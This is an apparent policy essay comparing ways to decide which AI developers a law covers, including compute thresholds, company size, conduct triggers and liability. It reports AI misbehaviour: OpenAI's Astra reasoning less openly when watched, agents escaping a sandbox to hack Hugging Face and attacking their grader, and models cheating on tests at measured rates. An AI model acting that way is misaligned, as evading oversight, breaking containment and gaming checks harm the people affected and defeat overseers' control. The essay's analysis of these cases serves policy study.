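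Revenue alone would also miss a rich laboratory that sells nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, had this gap because it set a revenue minimum even for its basic tier. The FRONTIER Act removes that minimum, so any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish reports and disclose incidents. But its heavier duties apply only to developers with both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still be exempt from them.

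The example of DeepSeek poses a harder objection to size triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that such a trigger may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence, and they think the largest developers would still need their own rules.

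The case for covering developers by size is stronger for risks that appear first at the frontier, such as a very capable agent that deceives its developer, than for risks that spread quickly. If open-weight models match today's best hackers during 2027, as Haigh expects, a size threshold will soon miss many of the models that worry cybersecurity officials. Covering a giant company whose models are harmless is a less serious mistake, because the company can afford the paperwork, although officials would waste some time reading it.

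### Anthropic's combined test

Anthropic has supported covering developers by size alone and by size combined with training compute. In July 2025 it proposed covering companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover a developer only if its models take more than 10^25 operations to train and it has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

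This compute line matches the EU's. It is lower than the line in the state laws, which matters because leading models can fall below that line, as Anthropic has disclosed about its own training runs. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The FRONTIER Act provides for a review every two years and lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic also says that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and that adding a capability-based threshold may then make sense.

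Three invented companies show how the tests differ. Birch is a start-up with no revenue that spends $200 million a year on AI research. Its model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train and gives unusually good advice on making pathogens. Cedar is a retail chain that spends $1.5 billion a year developing general-purpose assistants, but its best model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train and is well behind the leading models. Dogwood is a leading laboratory with $4 billion in AI revenue and $6 billion in research spending. It used efficient methods to train its best model with 8 × 10^25 operations.

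| Company | Compute above 10^26 (US states) | Compute above 10^25 (EU) | Research spending above $1 billion | Anthropic's combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cedar | No | No | Yes | No |
| Dogwood | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The combined test covers Dogwood and excludes Cedar, as a law aimed at leading laboratories should. It also excludes Birch, whose model is the most obviously dangerous of the three. Only the EU's threshold covers Birch, and it would not if better methods had cut the model's training compute below 10^25. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for Birch's training run would have cost about $28 million, which a small company with good investors could afford.

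A capability threshold could cover Birch if it were an alternative to the size test, but not if developers had to meet both. Anthropic leaves open which it would be. Someone would also have to test Birch's model, and the framework's testing duties apply only to companies it already covers.

Covered developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify each year that they follow it, and issue a risk report at least every six months. The reports would cover internal models that are much riskier than the public ones. An outside evaluator would review each report, with access to the unredacted version and to the developer's most capable models. These duties would apply to the company, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

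### When the government could halt a model

Anthropic's framework offers policymakers several options for a power to block dangerous models. Under one option, an agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, used an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if a risk assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. Most of these grounds concern the developer's conduct.

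The draft bill that followed, the AEGIS Act, has a much narrower trigger for government intervention. Politico reported on the draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic showed it to congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

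Despite its figures, this test would not work as a per se threshold, because the deaths would not have happened yet. A judge would have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable, imminent and large enough. A model almost certain to help somebody kill 30 people next week would still fall below the threshold. A model with a 1% chance each month of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 has an expected toll of 100 deaths a month, but a judge might not consider a 1% chance imminent.

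Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft bill would leave the government unable to act against a model likely to kill a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the bill's thresholds come from existing California law, in a statement that Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes at length. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the risks that developers must plan for and report, whereas the draft uses them to decide when the government may halt a model. A figure that is reasonable for safety planning may be far too high for deciding when to stop a release. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds.

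The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because its emergency power also depends on an imminent risk of harm on that scale. The bills differ more in who decides and how quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days by issuing a written finding, before any court ruled.

### The critics and Anthropic's answers

Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes in full the criticism of Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, who wrote that parts of the draft made him "viscerally angry". Calvin objects that the Commerce Department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to its findings. The judge would also have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving it available. The draft also appears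 to stop states from suspending models to prevent catastrophes. Calvin concludes that getting a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder than it is now.

Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared it to the emergency powers for workplace hazards and dangerous chemicals. Zvi replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue in court afterwards. Cimino also said that the draft would leave the government's other national security powers in place, which seems to conflict with the reported ban on suspensions by any other agency.

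Anthropic has reason to fear abuse of emergency powers. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought even someone who takes safety seriously might want weaker emergency powers if they distrusted the officials who would use them.

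Other critics see a large company writing its own rules. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that business interests won out over safety. He points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Developers would choose and pay their evaluators, so Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits.

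The size test puts the duties on companies like Anthropic and spares smaller ones, so it is not an obvious way for a large company to keep out rivals. Anthropic would gain more from the parts of the draft bill that override state laws and limit the government's power to halt a model. Anthropic's June framework said that Congress should override state laws only with federal rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores argues that the draft is weaker than that framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not override state laws at all. Ramakrishnan, who had argued for covering developers by size, still called the bill "astonishingly bad".

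The technology investor David Sacks made the opposite objection to the draft, warning that its 10^25 compute threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He would be right about a compute test alone, since training runs of that size are getting cheaper. But under the June framework, a start-up would be covered only if it also had $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law-firm summary, describes the bill as putting the framework's ideas into law. If the bill keeps the size test, few start-ups would have to comply.

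Anthropic said it would revise the draft's language on state laws to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down its models. Cimino also promised proposals on requirements for independent evaluators, and said the company was still working on how to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones.

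## The case for assessing developers' conduct

Thresholds based on compute, test scores or company size treat careful and careless developers alike. Critics of these thresholds would instead assess what a developer does, or what people use its models for. The most influential critic has been California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024.

SB 1047 would have required developers above its compute and cost thresholds to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to switch such models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The California Legislature's text of the bill also required a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026.

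In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

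His objections support two different kinds of law. The worry about small, dangerous models is a reason to test what models can do, whatever their size. The complaint about settings is a reason to regulate uses, but the setting is a poor guide to the risk of the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Someone could plan a biological attack with a chatbot's help at home, on an ordinary account, which is not a high-risk setting in any usual sense.

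The veto message also says little about how carefully developers behave, although most of the bill's duties concerned that. Zvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The dispute was therefore largely about scope. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but much lighter duties.

### Why equal compute can mean unequal risk

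Any trigger based on compute or capability treats two developers identically if their models match on those measures, even if one developer is much more careful. Suppose Elm and Fir each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the models turn out equally capable. Elm spends two months testing its model for hacking ability, keeps the weights on a few secured machines, releases the model to a small group first, and has staff review what its agents do. Fir tests for two days, lets most of its employees copy the weights, releases to everyone at once, and reads complaints once a week. A thief is more likely to get Fir's weights, and a criminal is more likely to get useful help from Fir's model.

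Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the general argument in an essay of 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In passages that Zvi quotes, he writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. This view suits Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful laboratory. Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks Amodei does not adequately support his claims about more powerful future systems.

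Much of the case for conduct-based triggers depends on the disputed question of whether good management can make a powerful model safe. If it can, regulators should concentrate on management. But if nobody can manage some models safely, a finding that the developer took care would be falsely reassuring, and regulators should assess what the model can do.

A company can handle the same model both carefully and carelessly, and its decisions affect the risk without changing the amount of compute used in training. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found its Astra model extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and do more safety tests. The testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told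 that somebody was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez adds that, since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

### Five ways to make conduct the trigger

A law can respond to behaviour in at least five ways, which differ in what sets off the legal consequences and when.

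| Form | What sets it off | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Carelessness that injures somebody | After the harm |
| Use | Putting AI to work in a listed setting, such as hiring or medicine | When that use begins |
| Activity | A listed practice, such as having AI carry out AI research | When the practice begins, even if no product exists |
| Event | A serious incident, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment | When the developer discovers the incident |
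| Own framework | Breaking safety rules that the developer wrote itself | When the developer breaks them |

The duty of reasonable care comes from tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue for compensation. It has no threshold, so a two-person start-up and Google are both judged by whether they behaved as a reasonable developer would have in their position. It also needs no new statute. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside regulation, with responsibility divided according to fault, and he does not want compliance with AI legislation to protect a company from lawsuits. But he rejects the view that liability is enough by itself. CalMatters reports that in November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The case may show how willing courts are to hold developers liable.

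A law based on use lists settings in which anyone using AI must, for example, check the system for errors and have a person review its decisions. The EU's AI Act has separate rules of this kind for areas such as employment and credit. This works well when the danger comes from the setting. A model that is harmless when drafting birthday messages can do real damage if it decides who gets a loan. But the duties often fall on the bank or employer instead of the developer, and the bank cannot retrain the model.

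Some risks arise before a model has any customers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. A law triggered only by general release would not have applied in those months, however Anthropic used the model internally, but a law triggered by the developer's activities could have. The activity that worries people most is using AI to develop the next generation of AI. This is already common at Anthropic, where *When AI builds itself*, the company's own report, says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code as of May 2026.

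In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the government specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies past that point would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They want any intervention to target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid putting cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. They are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend preparing for a slowdown.

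An event trigger doesn't require predicting which developers are dangerous. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, recounts that in the summer of 2026 METR investigated a group of OpenAI agents that had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them. Conduct like this can justify an investigation whatever the size of the model. But if one developer reviews its agents' actions and finds twelve incidents, while another never reviews them and learns of only one, the first appears to be worse. Regulations with event triggers therefore also need to require monitoring.

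The last form makes a developer's own promises enforceable. SB 53 does this for large frontier developers and, according to the California Assembly's analysis, prescribes no particular standards of its own. This lets the people who know most about the models write the rules and revise them quickly, but a company can limit its obligations by promising little. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy, so the document with legal force may not be the one that guides the company.

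Outside auditors can reduce this problem if they judge the framework itself. Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The draft Great American AI Act would also have had auditors assess whether the company's measures were adequate against catastrophic risk and recommend changes, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. An adequacy audit comes close to a reasonable-care judgement, but an expert makes it before any harm occurs, rather than a jury afterwards.

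### One release under a reasonable-care test

Suppose a developer, Fir, builds an agent that operates computers for business customers. In a few of Fir's tests, the agent breaks into machines unrelated to its task. An engineer proposes a monitoring system that stops the agent whenever it leaves the customer's network. The system would cost $6 million a year, including revenue from customers Fir would lose because the agent is slower. Fir releases the agent without it. Three months later, Fir's agent, working for a shipping company, breaks into a supplier's network to look up a delivery date and destroys records there. The supplier loses $40 million and sues Fir.

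The court must first decide whether Fir owed any care to a company that never bought its product. That depends mainly on whether the harm was foreseeable, which Fir's own test results make hard to deny. If Fir had run no tests, it could claim ignorance, but the court would ask what a reasonable developer would have found. Skipping tests is therefore a poor defence, whereas under a benchmark threshold a developer that tests lazily may escape coverage.

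Next comes the question of whether Fir was careless. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for this in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

When a precaution only reduces the risk, P is the size of the reduction. If the monitoring system would have cut the yearly chance of such a break-in from 30% to 5%, the expected saving is 0.25 × $40 million = $10 million. That is more than the $6 million cost, so Fir was careless. If the system had cost $12 million, leaving it out would have been reasonable. Courts seldom have figures like these, and a jury would more likely hear experts disagree about them. It would also hear whether other developers use such monitoring and whether Fir promised it in its published framework.

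The supplier must also show that the carelessness caused the loss. The system would have prevented 25 of every 30 such break-ins, so it would probably have stopped this one. If the only available system had been a weaker one that cost $1 million and cut the chance of a break-in from 30% to 20%, leaving it out would still have been careless, because the system would have saved $4 million on average. But it would have stopped only one in three break-ins, so the supplier would probably lose the case.

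Finally, the court may divide responsibility. If the shipping company had switched off a setting that requires the agent to ask permission before entering a new network, a jury might assign the company 30% of the fault, leaving Fir to pay $28 million.

Elm could have released a model trained with the same compute, paid for the monitoring and still suffered one of the remaining break-ins. It would then have a strong defence against a negligence claim. Unlike any size threshold, a reasonable-care test can distinguish between the two companies.

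The same arithmetic shows that liability gives companies too little reason to prevent disasters whose damage would exceed their assets. Suppose Fir's assets are worth $3 billion and its next model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, but Fir can lose at most $3 billion, so its own expected loss is only $3 million. A $6 million precaution that removed the risk would leave society $44 million better off in expectation, but Fir $3 million worse off.

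### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom's administration returned to the question after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026. In November, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The report's recommendations are not law, and the legislature does not return until 7 December.

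The agency recommends that the state, instead of each company, set baseline safety and security standards. State-licensed evaluators would turn these standards into tests and apply them throughout training, development and deployment. Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to prove they comply. If they could not, a court could bar them from developing any further models until they did. This would change the fifth form of trigger considerably, because a company could no longer meet its duties by writing itself an easy framework.

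Accounts differ on who would have to meet the standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to all AI companies. Wiblin describes minimum standards for every large frontier company, and Anadolu Agency's account in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* also limits the standards to major developers. The narrower reading is more plausible because, according to Wiblin, there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading laboratory in depth, let alone every company that makes an AI product.

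Several recommendations use events as triggers. Companies would report any loss of control over a model, even if it hurt no one, and the deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to two. The state could order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger passed.

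The most novel recommendations concern automated AI research. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used to have AI do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. These reports would cover how a company uses its computing power, whereas the 10^26 threshold measures how much computation went into a single model.

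A cap on the share of compute used for automated AI research would be difficult to draft. Under a 15% cap, a company might report that 12% of its compute goes to automated AI research and another 10% to "software maintenance" by AI agents, some of which speeds up its training code. The company is under the cap or well over it, depending on how the law classifies the maintenance. Wiblin warns about this kind of relabelling. The cap also wouldn't limit the total amount of automated research, because a company that doubles its computing power can double its automated research and stay at 15%.

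It is unclear whether the legislature will adopt the cap. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has endorsed standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but Wiblin points out that he did not mention the cap. A law that passes next year would normally not take effect until January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses treat it as urgent or the governor calls a special session.

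SB 1047 already included some of these ideas, such as regular outside checks and the ability to shut models down. The agency's version is stricter in places, since the checks would be continuous and the state could order the shutdown itself. Newsom objected in 2024 to how the bill selected models, and the incidents of 2026 seem to have persuaded his administration that the remedies were needed.

### Amodei's waiting period

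Amodei's November essay proposes a simpler rule for the same activity, under which a developer with a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its successors without people but may soon be able to.

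The wait is a fixed number of days, but it regulates conduct. It would mainly limit how fast a chain of self-improvement can run. If each model must wait 14 days before helping to build the next, a year has room for at most 365 ÷ 14, or about 26, generations. A 60-day wait allows about 6, and a 90-day wait about 4. Development today is far slower than these upper limits, so the rule would matter most if AI dramatically shortened the cycle. It would also slow progress less than one might infer from these figures, because a developer could keep using its older models during the wait.

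Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's 14-day rule. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could plausibly count as safety work and also make the next model more capable. A law would need someone other than the developer to decide which projects are exempt. Amodei also proposes that every frontier company host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who could at least see which projects use the new model.

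The New Indian Express raises the broader problem of verifying limits on self-improvement. Arms-control treaties such as SALT capped missiles that satellites could count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks, from outside, just like one answering users' questions. This is a strong argument against activity triggers that rely on outside observation, though a weaker one against triggers checked by inspectors inside the company, where records of computing jobs exist. Compute thresholds often depend on such records too, but a running total of operations is easier to audit than the purpose of each job.

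### How much behaviour varies between models

If all leading models behaved alike, there would be less reason to look beyond size. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of its own safety tests on 1 December 2026, and the results differ greatly between models. The company pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes. One of the 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

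The results cover 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

An agent with 50 opportunities to cheat in a working day would cheat about twice at Fable 5.2's rate and about 31 times at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate. Ordinary work may offer fewer such opportunities than scenarios that testers design, so these numbers are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often agents cheat in practice.

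Compute does not obviously explain the gap. xAI's Grok-3, released in early 2025, was already trained with more than 10^26 operations, yet the company's later model cheated in about half of its runs. From a compute threshold, a regulator would at most have learned that xAI and its rivals were worth examining.

However, the gap is only indirect evidence about conduct, because Gray Swan tested the models and did not inspect the companies. In a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan explains that models often learn to cheat when developers reward them for passing a check that they can pass without doing the work. Developers can choose better checks and look for cheating before release, so a high rate is a reason to ask what a developer did, but it does not prove carelessness. One company might closely supervise a model that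 cheats, while another might give an honest model far too much freedom. OpenAI has the lowest rate in the table, but it also released Astra after testers said they could not determine whether it was safe.

Other measurements confirm that models differ, but they don't confirm the exact order. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench gave Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating rate of 11%. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, had 39%, DeepSeek and Gemini had 75%, and Grok had 78%. Rates depend on how testers detect cheating. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to detect when models break a test's rules or go outside its scope, and treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor misses some cases.

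Models ranked differently in Gray Swan's results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI processes. Attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which did best, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google made both the worst model in the table above and the best one on this test. Regulators would have trouble reducing a company's behaviour to one score, and a new threshold based on cheating rates would bring back the problems of benchmark thresholds.

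How customers use a model also matters. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating effectively, which supports Newsom's point that the setting matters. With open-weight models, anyone can leave out such instructions, so the developer's choices during training matter more.

### Do rules on conduct cover more companies?

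The usual objection to rules based on use or risk is that they seem modest but cover far more companies than a compute threshold would. Hammond made this point about the EU's AI Act, and Ball and Ramakrishnan about Texas's HB 1709. Newsom's criteria are open to the same objection, since banks, clinics and employers all make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. The objection is correct as a criticism of broad laws on use.

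It applies much less to the other forms. Tort law already covers every company, but a careful company normally fills in no forms and pays for lawyers only if somebody sues. Automated AI research at the frontier takes leading models and a lot of computing power, so a rule on that activity would affect only a handful of developers. An event trigger costs a company little beyond monitoring if it has no incidents. A rule against developers breaking their own safety frameworks would affect only companies that must have a framework or choose to adopt one.

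The number of companies a law covers is also a poor measure of its total cost. If a rule on use required 10,000 employers to spend $3,000 each on checking their hiring software, it would cost them $30 million in total. A frontier law that cost six developers $8 million each would come to $48 million. The frontier law may still be the better policy, because those six can afford it and the harms it addresses are much worse.

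The objection is strongest against expensive duties that must apply before any harm occurs, such as California's proposed standards and continuous outside checks. Lawmakers cannot impose these duties on everyone who trains a model. They also cannot limit them to careless developers, because they would need the checks to find out who is careless. For these duties, supporters of conduct-based regulation still need some way to choose a small group of companies at the start.

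## What compute thresholds catch and what they miss

Current laws mostly use training compute to choose that small group. Supporters expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so a regulator who watches those models should miss little. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a threshold of 10^26 operations already misses a lot, including some of the best models available.

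### Frontier models under 10^26

In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and that some of these were at the frontier. This is the strongest evidence yet that a model can be among the world's best without crossing the threshold, because a developer knows its own totals. Outsiders previously had mostly estimates, which can be wrong by enough to put a model like GPT-4.5 on the wrong side of the threshold.

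McCandlish, however, gave no total for any model and did not explain how Anthropic counts. Suppose a model took 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. A developer that counts only pre-training could truthfully say the model is under 10^26, but under California's definition, which counts both, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Without totals, nobody can tell how far a legislature would have to lower the threshold to cover these models, since 9 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^24 are both under 10^26. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer because it wants a federal threshold of 10^25, though that would cover more of its own models.

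The legal effect on Anthropic is probably small. "Most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded 10^26, which is enough to make the company a frontier developer under SB 53, so it would still have to publish and follow a safety framework. But SB 53 also requires a report with each new frontier model, and Anthropic would not have to produce one for models below the threshold. A company whose models all stayed below it would have no duties under the law.

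A Carnegie Endowment article on SB 53 (2025) had already named DeepSeek as a company in that position. The company's latest models fell below the threshold, but in US government tests they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those tests measured how well the safeguards held, which training compute would not show even with a lower threshold.

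In 2024, Transformer could argue that a compute threshold set between two generations of models would cover the whole new generation and little else. In 2026, a threshold of 10^26 operations did not do that, though more compute may still produce better models and the Claude models above the threshold may well be Anthropic's strongest.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off their safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because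 it might hold the answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's own report, as covered in Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging that the company tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

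OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. In its November 2026 report, California's Government Operations Agency found that reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold had kept the incident out of the law's scope. KQED had given two other reasons in July: SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) writes that the state said the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which could refer to any of these three reasons.

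The explanations are compatible, because an incident has to satisfy every condition before a company must report it. If KQED is right, lowering the compute line would not have been enough to require a report. So the incident is good evidence that the line can miss models able to break into a real company, but weaker evidence that a better line would have made California's law work.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047, according to Pho. SB 1047 imposed much heavier duties, but it used the same 10^26 threshold and added a cost test. If the incident fell outside SB 53 because of the compute threshold, it would have fallen outside SB 1047 too.

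### Better algorithms

*Beyond FLOPs*, an article by two lawyers, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online *Digest*, gives several examples of designs that reach the same ability with fewer operations. One is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that bases each prediction on only some of the preceding text. It performed about as well as standard models trained on more than six times as much data. For models of the same size, that means Griffin used roughly a sixth of the training compute.

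Mixture-of-experts models save compute in another way, by using only some of their parameters for each token. If a model with a trillion parameters used all of them on 20 trillion tokens, training would take 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If it used a tenth of them for each token, training would take 1.2 × 10^25. The second model is usually weaker than the first, but much better than its compute total alone would suggest.

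To see what such progress does to a threshold, suppose that the compute needed for a given ability halves every h years. An ability that takes C operations today will take

C × (1/2)^(t/h)

operations after t years. If h is one year, what took 10^26 operations takes 5 × 10^25 after one year, 2.5 × 10^25 after two and 1.25 × 10^25 after three. A developer could then build a model as able as the ones that first crossed the US line while using an eighth of the compute.

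The estimates that Pistillo and colleagues cite imply a faster rate, with a halving every nine months. The more recent *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, finds that the cost of getting a given test score out of a model has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026). That is about a 13-fold fall each year, but it would greatly overstate the fall in training compute, because it measures the cost of running a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper.

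Progress may also speed up as AI does more of the research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but this estimate is based on performance on tasks, so it doesn't translate directly into compute. The last row below shows what would happen if the halving time fell from a year to six months.

| Compute for a given ability halves every | What took 10^26 takes, three years later | Years until it takes less than 10^25 |
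|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
| 9 months | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 |

Developers can also use efficiency gains to build more capable models. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a training run of 10^26 operations in 2029 would match one of 8 × 10^26 in 2026. If every leading laboratory used its gains this way, a fixed threshold would still cover all the newest abilities and would miss only older ones that regulators had first seen years before. Supporters of compute thresholds can accept that, because governments would have had time to prepare. McCandlish's statement is more troubling because it concerns new frontier models, whose abilities may appear below the threshold before any regulator has examined them.

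### More computing at the time of use

A model can also gain ability after training by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer, or working inside software that gives it tools and a memory. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none imposes any duty based on the compute used to run a model.

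Changing a model's tools and inputs can make a large difference to its performance. The *State of AI Report* describes a test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% of 100 software problems. After testers changed its tools, the information it received and the feedback on its work, it solved 65.5%. Its parameters stayed the same, so its training compute did too.

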